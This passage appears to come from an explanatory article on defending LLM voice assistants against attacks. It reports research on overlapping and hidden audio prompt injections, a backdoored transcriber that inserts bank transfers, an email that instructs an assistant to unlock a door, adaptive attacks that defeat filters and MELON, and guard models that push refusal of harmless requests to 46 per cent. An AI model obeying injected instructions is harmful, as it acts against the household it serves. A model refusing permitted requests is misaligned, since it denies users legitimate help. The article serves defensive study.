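Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home on its speakers and displays. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, people can ask it to turn off every light except those in the office. They can make several requests at once or change their minds mid-sentence, and Google's *Gemini for Home voice assistant* advertises that they don't need to memorise phrases. According to Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*, subscribers can also create automations by voice, so a single malicious command might set up an action that repeats every night.

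Several checks need a transcript, but Amazon's launch description doesn't specify whether the language models receive the audio or a transcript. Google mentions "improved speech recognition" on its newest speaker, but that is compatible with either design.

### What changes for each check

Some language models process sound directly, without needing a transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* describes two main designs. One converts the sound into tokens, units that the model processes alongside text tokens. The other converts acoustic features into the same kind of numbers the model uses to represent words. A provider can still run a separate speech recogniser for security, but its transcript may differ from the language model's interpretation of the sound.

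| Check | What changes with a language-model assistant |
|---|---|
| Matching recordings between homes | Little, because it compares sounds before any model interprets them |
| Classifying the words and application, as Twice does | One request may be long, freely worded and involve several applications |
| Rejecting requests that match no intent well | There is no short list of intents to match |
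| Comparing two transcripts | The provider may have to add a recogniser just for this |
| Examining activity inside the model | The detector needs access to every model that might handle the request |
| Comparing the action with household habits | The check can use the tool call instead of the intent |

The requirement for access to every model is awkward for Amazon, which picks the best model for each request from a set that includes its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude.

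Checks on habits need more data as the number of possible actions grows. If an assistant offered 10,000 actions, there would be 240,000 combinations of action and hour of the day, and a household giving 20 commands a day would need about 33 years to give that many commands. The provider could instead group actions by their consequences, such as opening a door, spending money or sending private data. Ten groups would produce only 240 combinations, but the check would then treat paying for a taxi and buying a gift card as the same action.

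Matching recordings has a smaller weakness. If a broadcast command plays while people are talking to their assistants, each home records the same command mixed with a different voice. When the voice is louder than the command, the fingerprint may mostly reflect the voice, so the recordings may not match.

### Commands played while the user is speaking

A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party puts in material a language model processes, so that the model acts on it as if it came from the user. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested spoken injections that overlap with a genuine request on 11 models that accept sound. They used ten kinds of attack, including ultrasonic commands, distorted speech and commands in a foreign language.

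On average, the models followed the malicious instruction in 49 per cent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 69 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 27 per cent. But Flash-Lite also completed only 42 per cent of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have resisted more attacks partly because it often fails to follow instructions of any kind. The models used simulated tools, and another language model helped judge the results, so these figures don't measure how often attacks would succeed against assistants in people's homes.

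Liu and colleagues also built a defence that splits the recording into two tracks, the main voice and a possible second source. It represents the voice in each track as a list of numbers, e₁ and e₂, and calculates their similarity:

S = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A value near 1 suggests the same speaker. The defence blocks the request only if the second track is loud enough, S is below a threshold, and a transcript of the second track contains meaningful speech. The threshold for S depends on how loud the second track is, because quiet voices are harder to compare. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the models:

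| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic command | 82% | 34% |
| Pulsed sound | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| High-frequency sound | 71% | 2% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Speech disguised as noise | 49% | 6% |
| Altered speed | 42% | 20% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 49% | 14% |

This is a large improvement, but the false-positive rate depends heavily on the background noise. The defence flagged none of 200 genuine requests with noise from a public station, 3 with noise from a park, 28 with noise from a cafeteria and 70 with noise from a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family kitchen with the television on may be more like the cafeteria than the park. At the cafeteria's rate of 14 per cent, a household giving 20 commands a day would get nearly three false alarms.

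The defence also assumes that the attacker's voice differs from the user's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less reliable against a replayed or cloned voice. This limitation matters in practice, given the results that He and colleagues obtained with imitated voices on Alexa.

### Malicious sounds in recordings

An attacker can also hide an instruction in a recording that the user asks the assistant to process, such as a meeting or a song. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models* tested this attack on 13 models with publicly available weights. Average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 per cent across six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing ordinary requests and misusing tools.

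The researchers then played sounds prepared on the public models to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, causing unauthorised tool calls in 41 to 65 per cent of trials. Abdullah and colleagues had found that sounds computed to fool one recogniser hardly ever fooled another, but these commercial agents were closely related to the public models. Keeping a model's weights secret offers less protection if the company publishes a similar model. A newly made sound may succeed less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers used only sounds that had already worked on the public models.

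They also tried several defences:

- Adding a warning and examples of attacks to the model's instructions reduced the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.
- Asking the model to compare its response with the user's request detected 28 per cent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 4 per cent.
- Hiding part of the sound from the model and measuring how much its predictions changed gave equal error rates of 21 to 36 per cent.
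- Four of WaveGuard's transformations gave AUCs below 0.6, little better than chance.

WaveGuard could not compare transcripts in this test because these models answer in their own words. The researchers compared the probabilities of the models' predictions instead, so the poor result doesn't show that comparing transcripts fails. WaveGuard appears to lose much of its value without transcripts, although the attack also differed from those it was designed to detect.

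Monitoring the model's attention worked better and found 93 per cent of attacks, as long as the attacker had not adapted to it.

A speech recogniser can itself introduce a false instruction. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers modified speech models to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. They passed the transcripts to agents built on four language models, and all four made harmful transfers in a simulated environment. The audio is the owner's real speech, so speaker recognition, liveness detection and fingerprints would not detect the attack. A second, uncompromised recogniser could expose the added words, so the parallel systems proposed by Cheng and colleagues could help here, although they were not designed for this purpose.

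### Guard models and harmless requests

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens input before it reaches the main model. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one by adding a small classifier to the part of Whisper that analyses sound. It checks the audio while Whisper transcribes it, rather than waiting for the transcript.

In its developers' test, the system detected 293 of 300 malicious recordings and wrongly flagged one of 647 harmless ones. Actors recorded all of them in English in a studio. The two groups were easy to tell apart, with harmless requests such as setting a timer and malicious ones such as asking for a user's credit card number. Four of the seven missed attacks had significant background noise. The one false alarm involved a non-native accent and overlapping speech, both common in homes.

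*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* tested the same guard independently on ten open models. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a harmful request it should refuse. The study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and compared the guard with a defensive prompt, an added instruction meant to make the model more cautious.

| Defence | All attacks that succeeded | Success of openly worded jailbreaks | Success after trying 20 ways of speaking | Harmless requests refused |
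|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.6% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceSHIELD | 16.5% | 0.4% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The guard stopped nearly all openly worded jailbreaks but hardly any from an attacker who could try different voices, accents and speeds. It added a delay of only 0.14 seconds, so its main drawback was the extra refusals. The defensive prompt stopped more attacks but caused the models to refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. The models refused 17 per cent of these requests even without a defence, so the requests were probably more sensitive than "turn on the light", and the refusal rates may not apply to everyday household commands.

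Jailbreaks also differ from the attacks in the earlier sections because the speaker is the attacker and usually wants a harmful answer. A guard trained on jailbreak requests would not recognise "Unlock the front door" as harmful. The results are more useful as a general warning about guard models, because the false-positive rate of 0.15 per cent in the developers' test did not carry over to different requests.

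Other designs consider sound as well as words. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) use one component to detect suspicious voices and sounds and another to check a transcript, then combine the results under rules for each application. They report a 15 per cent gain in accuracy over Gemini 3 as a guard, with nearly half the delay. They focus on harmful content and imitated voices, so an ordinary household command could still pass. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests for false alarms, in which models refuse speech that seems harmful by itself but is harmless given the background sounds.

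### Instructions in emails and calendars

An assistant that reads email or web pages can receive a malicious instruction without any sound. Suppose Maya asks for a summary of her email, and one message contains an instruction to unlock her front door. The microphone records only Maya's genuine request, so checks on her voice, the sound and the wording should all accept it. The assistant encounters the malicious instruction later, when it opens the message.

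A provider can screen the text of the message with an input filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four such filters and eight other defences for language models against adaptive attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

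The automated attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many genuine messages. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

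People were even better than the automated method at finding weaknesses. More than 500 took part in an online competition to defeat the defences. On a selected set of tasks, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated method succeeded in 69 per cent.

These results apply directly to email and calendar entries, which are also text, but less directly to speech. In the automated tests, the attacker could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt and had a lot of computing power. Someone attacking a smart speaker would usually see only whether the command worked, and the malicious wording would also have to work after speech recognition had transcribed it. But an attacker can practise on a speaker at home, and the jailbreak study shows that 20 spoken versions of a request can be enough to make a guard nearly useless.

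Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, partly because they are easy to add. It is therefore reasonable to use a filter alongside other protection, but not to rely on it alone to control whether a door opens.

### Checking the action before it happens

An instruction can open a door only if the assistant makes a tool call to the lock, whether the instruction comes from a microphone, a song or an email. A sanity check on the tool call therefore covers attacks that a check on the input would miss, as well as the model's own mistakes. When Amazon launched Alexa+, it acknowledged that language models can be unpredictable and that this is not acceptable when they control devices in a home.

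One way to check a tool call is to test whether the user's request caused it. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, runs the language model twice, first with the real request and then with an instruction to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the material rather than the user. In Maya's case, a call to unlock the door in both runs would suggest that the email caused it.

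Attackers defeated MELON in 76 per cent of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95 per cent when they did. The malicious text reaches the model in both of MELON's runs, so an attacker can write it to have a different effect in each. The same weakness affects any check in which a language model reads the attacker's text before judging the action.

A fixed rule avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on what the email contains. For example, the provider could require approval on a phone whenever the assistant tries to unlock a door after opening a message from outside the household. The rule could also use the household's record to require approval for an unlock command when nobody is home, even if no email is involved.

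Some evidence suggests that asking for confirmation helps. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models*, the model Voxtral-Mini often asked the user before sending an email. Attackers made it read a calendar and email the contents in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 83 and 95 per cent for the other two models tested. However, Voxtral-Mini itself controlled when to ask, and an attacker may be able to influence that. A separate program that always asks before certain actions would be harder to influence.

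Fixed rules don't work for every command. If a household sends several emails a day, a rule based on its habits will probably allow another, even one that contains private data. The provider could check the recipient against the owner's contacts, but that would also interrupt a first email to a new plumber. Someone also has to decide which actions need approval, and that list will change as the provider adds services.

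Actions on websites are harder to check than tool calls. A tool call to buy a ticket identifies the purchase, but an assistant using a website may only report that it clicked a button, so the check would have to recognise which click commits the owner to pay. For purchases through a stored payment method, the provider could instead check the payment itself, since the amount and recipient are known at that point. Automations need a similar check when someone creates them, because everyone may be asleep when they run.
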